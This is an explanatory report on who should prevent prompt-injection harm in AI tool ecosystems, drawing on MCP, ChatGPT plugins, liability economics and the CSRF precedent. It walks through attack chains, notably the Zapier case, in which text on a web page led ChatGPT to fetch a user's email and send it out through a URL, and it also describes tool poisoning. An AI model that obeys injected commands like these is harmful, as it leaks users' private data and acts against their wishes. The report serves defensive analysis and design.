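# Preventing harm from prompt injection in AI tool ecosystems: what the assistant platform should do and what tool developers should do

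## How an injected command reaches a tool, and who controls each step

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places an instruction, called an injected command, in text that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model follows it although the user never gave it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples. In one, a user asks an assistant to research apartments, and hidden text in a listing leads it to recommend that listing regardless of the user's criteria. In the other, a user asks an assistant to answer the night's emails, and one email leads it to find bank statements and send them to the attacker.

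The harm an injected command can do grows with the assistant's access to tools. A chatbot that only answers questions can give bad advice, but an assistant with access to a mailbox, a file store and a payment page can also send emails, delete files and buy things. Several parties control the steps between the attacker's text and these actions. One company runs the model, other companies supply the tools, the user grants them access, and often an employer owns the accounts. Which of them should prevent the harm depends a good deal on what each can see and stop.

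Prompt injection is about as old as public chatbots. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls coining the term in 2022, after an older attack on databases. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave an early academic account of the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves text where the model will find it and never talks to the model directly. The paper demonstrated attacks on purpose-built applications and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

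### Platforms, tools and the Model Context Protocol

An assistant platform is the company and software that run the model, connect it to outside services and show the user what is happening. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are examples. A tool is a function the assistant can call, such as "send email" or "search flights". The tool developer is the third party that builds the tool and runs the service behind it. Platforms list bundles of tools as plugins, apps or connectors.

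Most assistants now discover and call third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its official introduction compares it to a USB-C port, which connects many devices through one type of plug (Model Context Protocol). The maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026 and reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

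Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the assistant application, so it belongs to the platform. A server offers tools and usually belongs to a tool developer. The host connects to each server through a separate client, a small connector that it creates. The host also enforces security policy, handles consent and keeps the full conversation. Servers receive only the context they need; by design, they should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The designers also wanted servers to be very easy to build, and left the complicated coordination to the host.

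### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Prompt injection is named after an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and an insecure application runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and pass the visitor's text separately, as a value that the database engine can never interpret as a command.

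Language models do not separate instructions from data, as David C explained for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A model receives a single stream of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The user's request and the web page the user wants summarised arrive in that same stream, and nothing inside the model marks one as instruction and the other as data. David C therefore expects that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

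Platforms wrap each piece of text in hidden tags that name its source, or role, and train models to give the user's text more authority than a tool's output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how strongly these tags affect a model's internal activations. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the tag from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the trace that the tag left. The researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave "user" an average probability of between 76 and 88 percent, and "tool" no more than 20 percent, which means that how the text sounded outweighed its tag.

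This confusion also predicted how often the assistant obeyed an injected command. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command to steal a file inside 212 different framings, hid them in web pages and ran 1,000 attempts. The assistant obeyed 2 percent of the time when the command registered least as user speech and 70 percent of the time when it registered most. Ye and colleagues tested four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to later work.

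Training does help models resist injected commands. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, all but one of the models followed a conventional injected command in at most 2 percent of attempts. The researchers attribute that resistance to memory of familiar attack patterns, because success rates rose steeply when they changed the form of the attack. A platform can make its model harder to fool, but it also has to plan for attacks that succeed, when the outcome depends on the system around the model.

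### One request, from connection to result

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. That summer, *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 of them and described the life cycle of a request. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) described much the same sequence for MCP. For example, a user might connect a mail tool and a web-reading tool, then ask for a summary of a web page.

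The sequence begins before the request, when the user connects the mail tool. The user signs in to the mail service and grants the tool a scope, a limited set of permissions on that account.

Next, the tool's description enters the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its output. The platform requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, plain-language description and input specification. The developer may also attach tool annotations, labels that declare, for instance, that a tool only reads data. The developer's words then remain in the context whether or not anyone uses the tool. Iqbal and colleagues found a plugin for writing Amazon product listings whose description told ChatGPT always to reply in English. With the plugin enabled but unused, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English and continued in English for the rest of the session.

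A hostile developer could put something worse in a tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning. It appears to be rare. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reported a scan of 14,353 MCP servers that detected no cases, with a statistical upper bound of 0.027 percent on the share of servers affected. That bound accounts for sampling error but not for poisoned descriptions that the scanner failed to recognise. An attacker has an easier way in, because anyone can write a web page or send an email.

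The injected command arrives in a web page that the model fetches with the web-reading tool. The model then proposes another call by naming a tool and filling in its inputs, such as the mail tool with a search for recent messages. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model may choose when to invoke them. The message proposing the call has fields for the tool's name and inputs but none for the text that prompted it, so a call that the user wanted can look identical to one that a stranger's web page provoked.

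The platform sends the call, perhaps after a confirmation prompt that requires the user to allow or refuse the action. Since the July 2026 version, requests sent over the web include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block a particular tool without inspecting the rest of the message.

The developer's service then executes the call with the permissions that the user granted. The standard requires servers to validate inputs and control access. An injected call usually passes both checks because the inputs are well formed and the login is genuine. The result then returns to the platform and enters the context, where the model may use it to answer or to make another call. If the result contains text from outsiders, such as incoming email, it can bring in further injected commands.

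Iqbal and colleagues also listed who was responsible for what in OpenAI's plugin system:

- Plugin developers built and updated the plugin, hosted it on their own servers, supported authentication of both the platform and the user, and processed the data and commands that the platform sent.
- The platform reviewed plugins and offered them in its store, provided the sign-in screens, started plugins in response to the user's prompts, and carried the traffic between user and plugin.
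- Users installed and removed plugins, managed their accounts and issued the prompts.

No one on the list is responsible for checking whether a call came from the user's wishes or from something the model had read. The table below assigns these duties to the steps and adds what MCP has changed. Iqbal and colleagues did not include the employer, so its column is based on the control OpenAI gives organisations over which features their staff may use, and on where a company's own accounts and network lie on the route.

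| Step | Assistant platform | Tool developer | User | User's employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User connects the tool | Reviews and lists tools; provides the sign-in screen; can refuse a connection | Builds and hosts the tool; decides what access to request | Installs or removes the tool; grants the scope | Can switch features off for its staff |
| 2. Description enters the context | Sees the descriptions of all connected tools; can withhold any of them | Writes its own description and can change it later; cannot see the others | May see a separate description written for people | Can keep the tool out at step 1 |
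| 3. Model reads outside text | Sees the text and which tool returned it; can filter or label it | The developer of the reading tool sees what it returns and can clean it; other developers see nothing | Chooses the task; may never see hidden text | Can limit which company files and mailboxes the account opens |
| 4. Model proposes a call | Sees the proposal and the whole conversation before it | Sees nothing | Sees what the platform displays | Sees only what the platform logs for it |
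| 5. Platform sends the call | Can block it or ask the user first | Sees nothing until the call arrives | Can refuse, if the platform asks | Can block it, if it passes through the company's own gateway |
| 6. Service executes the call | Cannot see inside the service | Sees the inputs and the account; can check, refuse or ask the user | Can answer, if the service asks | Has the developer's powers where it runs the service itself |
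| 7. Result returns | Receives the result before the model does; can filter it | Writes the result; does not learn what the model does with it | Usually sees the model's summary of it | Sees only what the platform logs for it |

The platform can observe and change something at every step except the tool's execution, where the developer has final control.

### The Zapier case of 2023

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated these steps in the first months of ChatGPT plugins, in a post on his blog Embrace the Red titled *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. He had first noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a flight search through the Expedia plugin that the user hadn't asked for. An unwanted flight search does little harm, so he looked for a plugin with more authority. He found Zapier, a service that links applications. Its plugin let ChatGPT read a user's mail,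 Google Drive files and Slack messages once the user had granted access.

In the demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT to visit a page through a browsing plugin such as WebPilot. ChatGPT followed commands injected into the page and used the Zapier plugin to fetch the user's latest email. It then added a short summary of the email to the end of a web address on a server that the attacker controlled, and called the browsing plugin to open that address. This delivered the summary to the attacker without the user approving anything after the first request.

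Both plugins did what their developers built them to do. WebPilot opened two web addresses, and Zapier gave a user's mail to an assistant the user had authorised.

Zapier itself fixed the hole by requiring its own confirmation before the action went ahead. The confirmation was authenticated, meaning it depended on the user's login. Rehberger thought this essential, because an injected command could have told ChatGPT to click an ordinary confirmation link in the chat. The fix protected only Zapier's users. The developer of any other plugin with access to private data would have had to discover the problem and build the same defence.

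Rehberger therefore argued that the platform should, by default, prevent one plugin from triggering another, especially a high-stakes one. It should also show users which plugin is about to run and what data it will receive, and isolate the handling of untrusted text. He asked for a "security contract" and a threat model for plugins that would state in writing which dangers the platform handles and which it leaves to developers. Plugin developers had little or no guidance on this at the time. He also argued that ChatGPT should treat plugin output as potentially hostile, and that plugins should not rely on calls from ChatGPT to reflect the user's wishes.

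### The confused deputy

Rehberger classed the attack as a confused deputy problem, a term that computer security had used since the 1980s. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

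Hardy could not find the faulty line of code. The compiler had both its own permission to write in the directory and the permissions of the user who ran it, and it had no way to specify which to use. His remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

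ChatGPT played the compiler's role in the Zapier case, with authority from the user's login and instructions from a stranger's page. Hardy's remedy only partly applies, because the compiler could always distinguish the file name that came from the user and lacked only a way to act on the difference, whereas a language model does not reliably track who gave each instruction. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy. On that view, it is sensible to assume that the model will sometimes be confused and to restrict what it can do when it is.

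### Why the danger lies in the combination

Willison argues that confusion can lead to data theft only when one assistant has access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and some way to send information out. An assistant with all three is vulnerable, so he advises users to avoid the combination. Stolen text can be sent out unnoticed in the address of an image that a tool loads or a link that the user clicks. In the Zapier case, Zapier supplied the private data, while the browsing plugin supplied both the hostile page and the means of sending the data out.

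The test covers theft only. An injected command to delete files or place an order needs no way to send anything out.

Sometimes a single developer holds all three parts. Willison points to the MCP server of GitHub, the code-hosting service, which could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes that exposed it. That developer can see the whole danger in its own product. More often the user combines parts from different companies, which MCP makes convenient, and Willison concludes that the vendors can then do nothing to protect that user. His conclusion fits tool developers well but goes too far for platforms, which still handle every call.

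Tools that an attacker could use are common. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, looking for any that could carry out one of the attack's three stages, which are taking in outside text, collecting private data, and sending data out. They found 1,062 such tools (8.7 percent) on 370 servers (27.2 percent). These are tools that an attack could use, and some need the capability to do their job, as a tool that reads web pages has to take in outside text. The attack assumes that the attacker has not broken into the assistant or any server. The researchers attribute the weakness to permissions broader than the task requires and to the lack of a barrier between what a model reads and which tools it may then call.

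Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, asked who is responsible for supplying that barrier. They start with a case documented by the security firm Snyk, in which one server fetched a web page, a second read a local file, and the first then sent the file's contents away. Inspecting either server alone would have revealed nothing wrong. The attack would have been stopped by a rule that text from the network must not authorise reading a file and sending it out, but neither server was responsible for enforcing that rule, and no other component clearly was. They then translated the specifications of MCP and four other agent protocols into formal models and searched them for unsafe sequences. They reported 35 findings in the specifications themselves and 30 failures that appeared only when they combined components. No protocol assigned anyone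 to enforce security across the combination. These models show that the specifications permit a failure, but not how often it happens in practice.

Tool developers cannot close this gap by being more careful, because MCP keeps the necessary information from them. Its rule that servers should not see the conversation or one another protects users against prying tools, but it also means that a mail service asked to forward a message cannot tell that the assistant has just read a stranger's web page. The platform, through the host, knows which tools are connected, what the assistant has read and what it is about to send. It can still miss the attack, because any model it uses to look for injected commands can also be fooled.

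Developers had run into this limit by 2023. When Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to plugin vendors, they learned that at least one had already taken its problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it. OpenAI had not fixed it, and told the researchers that the issues they found posed no security risk to the platform.

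## The arguments for placing the duty on the platform or on the developer

A dispute like the one over OpenAI's plugins arose over MCP in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers at OX Security found that MCP's standard software kits can let a user's input run directly as a command on the machine. Anthropic, which created MCP, called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change it, so every developer who builds on the kits is exposed by default. The dispute raises the same question of whether the platform company should fix a problem once or leave each developer to fix it separately, although the flaw is not prompt injection.

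### The case for the platform

The platform runs the model that an injected command manipulates. It chose that model and decided how to present outside text to it. A tool developer has no influence over either decision.

The platform is also best able to recognize an attack, since it can compare a proposed action with everything that led up to it. Iqbal and colleagues recommended that platforms, much as phone and browser makers do, use a permission system to regulate each plugin's access to data and a sandbox to separate plugins from one another, with a defined channel for passing information between them. They also suggested that platforms host the plugins' code so that developers could not change it after review.

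Tools also combine in ways that no developer can foresee. In 2023 Willison was most worried about the "exploding variety" of plugin combinations, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity*. Twenty tools make 190 pairs, and a developer cannot test its tool against others it has never heard of. A platform can write one rule about what actions outside text may trigger and apply it to every pair, including pairs with tools that don't exist yet. It can also change a default for all its users in one update.

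Finally, the platform profits from the ecosystem. Each new tool makes its assistant more useful, and the platform decides how many tools to admit and how freely they may combine. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, explains that someone who pays for precautions, but not for the accidents that happen despite them, will do too much of the risky activity. A platform in that position would admit more tools, and let them combine more freely, than the benefits justify.

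### The case for the tool developer

The developer knows what its tool does. A platform may see a call named "update record", but only the developer knows whether the call corrects a spelling mistake or closes an account, and whether anyone can undo it.

The developer also holds the data and decides which functions to offer to assistants. David C advises designers to assume that an injected command can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. On that assumption, the developer sets the upper limit on the harm. If a mail service lets assistants write drafts but not send them, an injected command cannot use that service to send a user's bank statements to a stranger, even if the model follows it.

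A check that the developer builds into a tool's server works whichever assistant makes the call. Because MCP is an open protocol, the same server may receive calls from ChatGPT, Claude and an assistant written by a student. OpenAI's controls don't protect the student's users, but the developer's check protects users of all three assistants.

Such a check can also be ordinary code. For example, a bank's server can enforce a transfer limit even if an email has led the model to treat a payment as urgent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends limits of this kind, placed outside the model's reasoning, because methods for detecting injected commands are still immature. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

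The developer cannot tell an injected call from one the user wanted. A limit that stops the attacker's email also stops the user's, and a mail tool that cannot send mail is much less useful. The developer can ask the user directly for confirmation, as Zapier did, but then every service has to build its own confirmation step and the user has to respond to all of them.

### Shared duties, and the part of users and employers

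Industry bodies usually describe the duty as shared. The Frontier Model Forum asks model developers to keep working on defences against prompt injection. It asks deployers, the companies that serve an agent to users, to isolate the agent, restrict its privileges and monitor what it does. It also defines a role for companies that provide tools, but gives them no tasks.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) calls for exactly one accountable party for each component of a system. It gives agent platform providers "primary" responsibility for safety controls around tool execution, and gives application developers, who build products on top of AI models, "supporting" responsibility.

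CoSAI divides responsibility among four parties in a case where an injected command gets past a customer-service chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting it. The cloud provider is responsible for keeping its customers' systems separate, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is responsible for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and responding to the incident.

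This gives investigators a better starting point than four companies blaming one another, but it fits an MCP ecosystem poorly. In CoSAI's example, one application developer connects the chatbot to the database, whereas an assistant's user may connect a mail tool and a web-reading tool whose developers don't know of each other. None of CoSAI's eight roles is defined as supplying a tool to someone else's assistant. Dividing a system into components also doesn't determine who is responsible for an attack in which every component worked as designed, as in the Zapier case. CoSAI comes closest to an answer when it gives the platform primary responsibility for tool execution, since the tools are used together on the platform.

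Whoever connects the tools could also bear part of the duty. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user grants. A user who wants email summaries can grant permission to read email but not to send it. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) proposes that vendors enforce sandboxing and permissions, while customers vet extensions, manage integrations and set policies for their use.

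It is reasonable to expect an employer with a security team to study a tool before hundreds of staff connect it. It is much less reasonable to expect this of a person at home, who may see neither the injected command nor the danger in a combination of tools. In 2023 Willison suggested that assistants show users the full prompts they assemble, but even he expected this to give him only "a small chance" of spotting an attack, according to The Decoder. CoSAI accordingly asks users only to follow the policies, report problems and limit the data they enter.

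### The least-cost avoider

Economists ask who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party is called the "cheapest cost avoider", or least-cost avoider, an idea from Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. If that party has the duty, society spends the least on prevention and nobody duplicates the work.

Shavell points out that this reasoning relies on a strong assumption, namely that either party could prevent the accident alone by taking one fixed precaution. When precautions only reduce the risk, the best arrangement may need both parties. Economists then look for the levels of precaution that minimise

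x + y + p(x, y)L

Here x is the platform's spending on precautions and y is the developer's. L is the loss if an attack succeeds, and p(x, y) is the probability that one does, which falls as either party spends more. The last term is the expected loss, and the sum is the total cost to society of prevention and harm. Shavell uses an injurer and a victim, and writes h for the loss, but the same sum works for two companies. If spending can vary smoothly, each party should keep spending until its last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

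Some invented figures show how the answer can change. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in a given year if nobody takes precautions. The platform can buy a control for $20,000 that stops 80 percent of those attacks, and the developer can buy one for $30,000 that stops 70 percent. The two controls fail independently.

| Who takes precautions | Spending (x + y) | Probability of loss | Total cost if L is $1 million | Total cost if L is $5 million |
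|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Platform only | $20,000 | 2% | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Developer only | $30,000 | 3% | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Both | $50,000 | 0.6% | $56,000 | $80,000 |

With $1 million at stake, the platform should act alone, because the developer's control would cost more than it saves. Adding that control becomes worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about $2.1 million, so with $5 million at stake, both should act. Placing a duty on the developer therefore makes more sense for a tool that moves money than for one that looks up the weather, even if the platform can prevent harm more cheaply in both cases.

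The example also leaves out that one platform control can cover every connected tool, whereas twenty developers who each spend $30,000 spend $600,000 in total.

### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

Neither company will minimise the whole sum of its own accord, because each counts only the part of the loss that falls on itself. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studied what happens when several parties choose their own effort and the reliability of a system depends on all of them. He distinguished three cases and compared them to the defence of a city:

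- **Total effort.** Reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, like a wall whose strength depends on the combined work of its builders.
- **Weakest link.** Reliability depends on the smallest effort, like a wall that attackers can cross at its lowest point.
- **Best shot.** Reliability depends on the greatest effort, like a city with several walls of which only the highest matters.

In Varian's model, each party gains some value if the system works and bears a cost for each unit of effort. Under total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. That party does too little, because it ignores what the others would gain. It may also be the wrong party to do the work. For example, a bank with a great deal to lose may build defences that the platform could have built for less. The outcome is the same under best shot. Under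 weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort for everyone, since nobody gains by doing more than the party that does least.

The appropriate duties also differ between the cases. Varian shows that making the least-cost avoider bear the cost of failure works under total effort. It does not work in general under weakest link, where each party has to meet a standard of care. When parties have different costs, adding more parties makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

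Prompt injection combines these cases. A single harmful call has to pass through the platform and then the developer's service, and either can stop it, which resembles the best-shot case. But an attacker who can try many tools needs only one that a developer has handled carelessly, which is a weakest-link problem.

If safety depends on every developer, the risk grows with each tool a user connects. Suppose a user connects 20 tools and each developer independently has a 95 percent chance of handling its tool safely. The chance that all 20 are safe is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If each developer reaches 99 percent, that chance rises to about 82 percent. For it to reach 95 percent, each developer would need to reach about 99.7 percent.

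The actual risk is somewhat lower than calculated, for two reasons. Many tools use the same software kits, so their failures tend to coincide, which makes it more likely that all 20 are safe. An unsafe tool may also have no access to data worth stealing, or no way to send that data out. But 20 individually safe tools can still be dangerous in combination.

A platform control helps because it covers every tool. If it caught nine in ten of the developers' failures and missed the rest at random, the chance that no failure got through would rise from 36 percent to about 90 percent.

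But the platform's misses are unlikely to be random. An attacker who finds wording that gets past the platform's control can send it to every user, and a faulty update can break a default for everyone at once. If each of a platform's million users separately has a 1 percent chance of exposure in a year, about 10,000 people are exposed every year. If there is instead a 1 percent chance each year that the control fails for everybody, the average is the same, but in most years nobody is exposed and in a bad year a million people are. A loss of that size is harder to absorb, and the chance to reach every user gives attackers more reason to look for a flaw. Developers' own limits are valuable because they can still hold when the platform's control has failed.

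The order in which the parties act also affects the result. Varian found that when reliability depends on the parties' total effort, the system is never more reliable if one party commits first than if both choose at once, and is sometimes less reliable, because the first party can do nothing and leave the work to the other. Platforms are well placed to do this, since they publish their rules before developers build for them. A platform that declares a risk the developers' responsibility may get them to deal with it, even if the platform could have done so with less effort.

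### Cross-site request forgery and the browser default

The web has already had a version of this dispute. A browser stores a cookie for each site the user has logged in to, and for many years it attached that cookie to every request to the site. A hostile page could make the browser send a request to the user's bank, and the bank would see a genuine login. In this attack, called cross-site request forgery (CSRF), the browser is a confused deputy. Rehberger named the Zapier attack "Cross Plugin Request Forgery" on Embrace the Red because of the resemblance.

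*A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies* reports that cross-site request forgery was known by 2001. For most of the next two decades, each website had to defend itself. The usual method was a token, a secret value that the site placed in its own forms and expected back with each request. A hostile page could not read the token, so the site could reject its requests. Every site had to do this correctly for every sensitive action.

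Browser makers could see which site a request came from, and researchers had proposed removing cookies from unwanted cross-site requests as early as 2006. In 2016 Google's Chrome began to support SameSite, a setting that websites could use to make the browser withhold a cookie from such requests, but each website still had to apply it. In 2020 Chrome made a moderate version of the setting, called Lax, the default for any cookie whose website had not specified a SameSite setting. Under Lax, the browser withholds the cookie from most requests that other sites trigger but still sends it when the user follows an ordinary link.

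The default mattered because most sites relied on it. In *The State of the SameSite*, Khodayari and Pellegrino followed the 500,000 most popular websites from June 2019 to March 2021. By the end, almost five years after Chrome introduced the setting, only 18.94 percent of sites had chosen a valid policy and 80.7 percent relied on the browser's default. Compagna and colleagues examined 3,534 popular sites around the time the default changed and found that only about 10 percent changed their approach in response, most often by switching the protection off for some or all of their cookies. In January 2020, 96 percent of the cookies that sites set for themselves had no SameSite setting, so the new default would protect them without any work by the developer.

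After the change, Khodayari and Pellegrino checked by hand a sample of 633 cross-site requests that the default might affect, from 211 popular sites. They found that 120 of the requests, about 19 percent, no longer worked. Of those, 93 were for advertising or tracking, and only one was for signing in through another service.

The default also left gaps that only websites could close. Lax relies on the assumption that following a link never changes anything important, but 10.3 percent of the state-changing requests that Khodayari and Pellegrino found on the top 1,000 sites used the same method as a link. They tested 264 of these requests and could forge seven. Compagna and colleagues tested 20 sites that had deliberately switched the protection off for their login cookies and found CSRF vulnerabilities on nine.

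Chrome also had to exempt new cookies for two minutes to keep sign-in systems working. In 2024, Willison quoted Frederik Braun, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, as saying that the default broke many websites without the exemption and left many attacks possible with it. Mozilla paused the change and worked on a different protection.

Both studies measured coverage and remaining holes, not how many attacks the default prevented. Website frameworks also deserve some of the credit. In 2017, three years before Chrome's change, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks web security risks, dropped CSRF from its top ten, partly because more of these frameworks had secure defaults. But with both browsers and frameworks, a few central suppliers protected many developers who would not have acted on their own.

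The browser's approach would be harder to apply on an assistant platform. A browser can determine with certainty which site started a request. An assistant platform can determine which tool returned each piece of text, but it cannot determine from a proposed call which piece of text caused it. A platform default would therefore have to be cruder than SameSite and would probably break more of what users want.

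### Why prompt injection has no parameterised query

SQL injection is the best precedent for a duty on developers. Attackers had been using it since the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. David C credits a decade of break-ins and data leaks with producing better defaults and methods, and reports that SQL injection is now rare in websites. Website developers could apply the main remedy, the parameterised query, without anyone else's help. They had written the vulnerable code and could see all of it, which made them least-cost avoiders in almost the pure sense that Shavell describes.

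Even so, the success is incomplete. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second and CSRF third. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software flaws, compiled the list from 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). Attackers are known to have exploited four of the SQL injection flaws and none of the CSRF flaws. The list covers reported flaws in all kinds of software, so it is compatible with David C's observation about websites. It also shows that some developers still omit an easy and reliable precaution decades after others learned to take it.

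Developers could solve SQL injection only because the database engine keeps data separate from commands. Language models do not provide this separation for tool developers. Platforms can mark outside text, scan it for attacks, or train models to prefer the user's instructions, but David C regards all of these as attempts to impose the separation on a technology that lacks it. He is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.

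Tool developers therefore could not fulfil a duty that rested on them alone. A website developer can prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries throughout, but the developer of a mail tool can clean and label every message and still pass on a sentence that misleads the model, because the tool's purpose is to deliver text written by strangers. The developer can limit what its own tool does afterwards, but cannot control what the model does with other developers' tools.

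David C instead recommends safeguards in ordinary code that restrict what the system can do, and endorses a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, an assistant that has read an email from a stranger should be able to do only what its user would let that stranger do. Only the platform can apply this rule across several companies' tools, because only it knows what the assistant has read.

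The argument also counts against leaving everything to the platform. If no one can make the model reliable, some injected calls will get past whatever the platform builds, and only the developer's service can still refuse them. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. For a tool that can empty a bank account, that may mean not offering the function to assistants, which the developer can decide alone.

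## How a mandatory confirmation works

Some injected calls will get past any defence inside the model, so platforms also try to stop them after the model proposes them and before they reach the developer's service. The usual method is a confirmation prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some kind of approval at run time.

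A confirmation is mandatory only if the platform's own code, rather than the model, holds the call until the user answers. When an assistant writes "Shall I send this?" in the chat, the model generates the question, and an injected command can tell it not to. For a mandatory confirmation, the platform determines whether the call needs one, classifies the action's risk, displays the action, links the user's answer to a particular call, and decides whether to remember the answer. Tool developers have the most influence over the risk classification, and on some platforms they also write part of the display.

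### What triggers the prompt

In ChatGPT, the trigger depends on a permission level that the user or an employer chooses. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels as of late 2026:

- Always ask: ChatGPT asks before it reads information from an app and before it changes anything.
- Allow read actions: ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before making changes.
- Allow low-risk actions: ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically. It may ask about a higher-risk action or refuse it.
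- Allow all actions: ChatGPT performs any supported action without asking.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* listed the recent setting names "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". The standard menus for a whole account or workspace omit "Allow all actions", which OpenAI describes as carrying elevated risk, but it may still appear in the settings for a single app or connected account.

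In a company workspace, administrators choose the default permission level and can set a different one for each app. The level determines only when ChatGPT asks for approval. The app keeps the access the user granted when connecting it, and OpenAI tells users who want to remove that access to disconnect the app. In many apps, administrators can also turn individual read and write actions on or off. This is a stronger control because if an administrator turns off the action that sends email, no one can approve it by mistake. For actions that a developer adds later, OpenAI lets administrators enable all of them, only those that read, or none.

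Anthropic offers three settings for Claude's connectors: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The owner of a company account can apply a setting to single actions or to whole categories, such as all read-only tools, and staff cannot override the owner's choice. If an employee's role has its own limit, Claude applies the stricter of the two. On Anthropic's platform for software developers, tools from MCP servers default to "always ask", so a tool newly added to a server cannot run without approval. Anthropic's built-in agent tools default to "always allow".

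According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot asks the user for confirmation by default before it sends any data to a plugin, even to look something up. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents, uses signatures instead of a general setting. The user signs a particular shopping cart after seeing it, or signs limits in advance for purchases the agent will make while the user is away.

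On all of these systems, the platform or the protocol defines the options, and the user or employer picks one. The tool developer has no say in how cautious the user is, but helps draw the distinction between reading and writing, or between low and high risk, that most of the settings rely on.

### How the platform classifies an action

The simplest classification relies on the type of web request. Web services conventionally use a GET request to retrieve something and other types, such as POST and DELETE, to change something. GPT Actions, an older way to connect a web service to a customised version of ChatGPT, start from this convention and let the developer override it with a field named x-openai-isConsequential. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives the rules:

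- If the field is true, ChatGPT must ask the user before every run and does not show an "always allow" button.
- If the field is false, ChatGPT shows the "always allow" button.
- If the field is absent, ChatGPT treats GET requests as false and all other requests as true.

OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. If the value is false, the user still sees the first prompt but can turn off all later ones with one click.

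The platform therefore sets the default, and the developer can change it in either direction. A careful developer can require confirmation for a GET request that reveals medical records, but one who finds confirmations annoying can mark a POST request as inconsequential. The default also misses some risky requests, because some websites use GET to change something, and a GET request can carry data out in its web address, as in the Zapier case.

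Microsoft 365 Copilot reads the same field for plugins that developers attach to specialised agents. By default, it offers "always allow" for GET requests but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE requests, and developers can use the field to reverse either default. Microsoft advises developers to set the field to true for any action with side effects. But its own example sets it to false for a POST request that creates a reminder, which suggests that developers readily choose convenience over confirmation when the side effect is small.

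Copilot's confirmation prompt shows the user the data Copilot is about to send. If an injected command has put private information into a request that only looks something up, the user has a chance to notice.

In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol introduced four tool annotations to replace the single field. All four are optional, and each has a cautious default. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to set three of them explicitly before ChatGPT will list a plugin.

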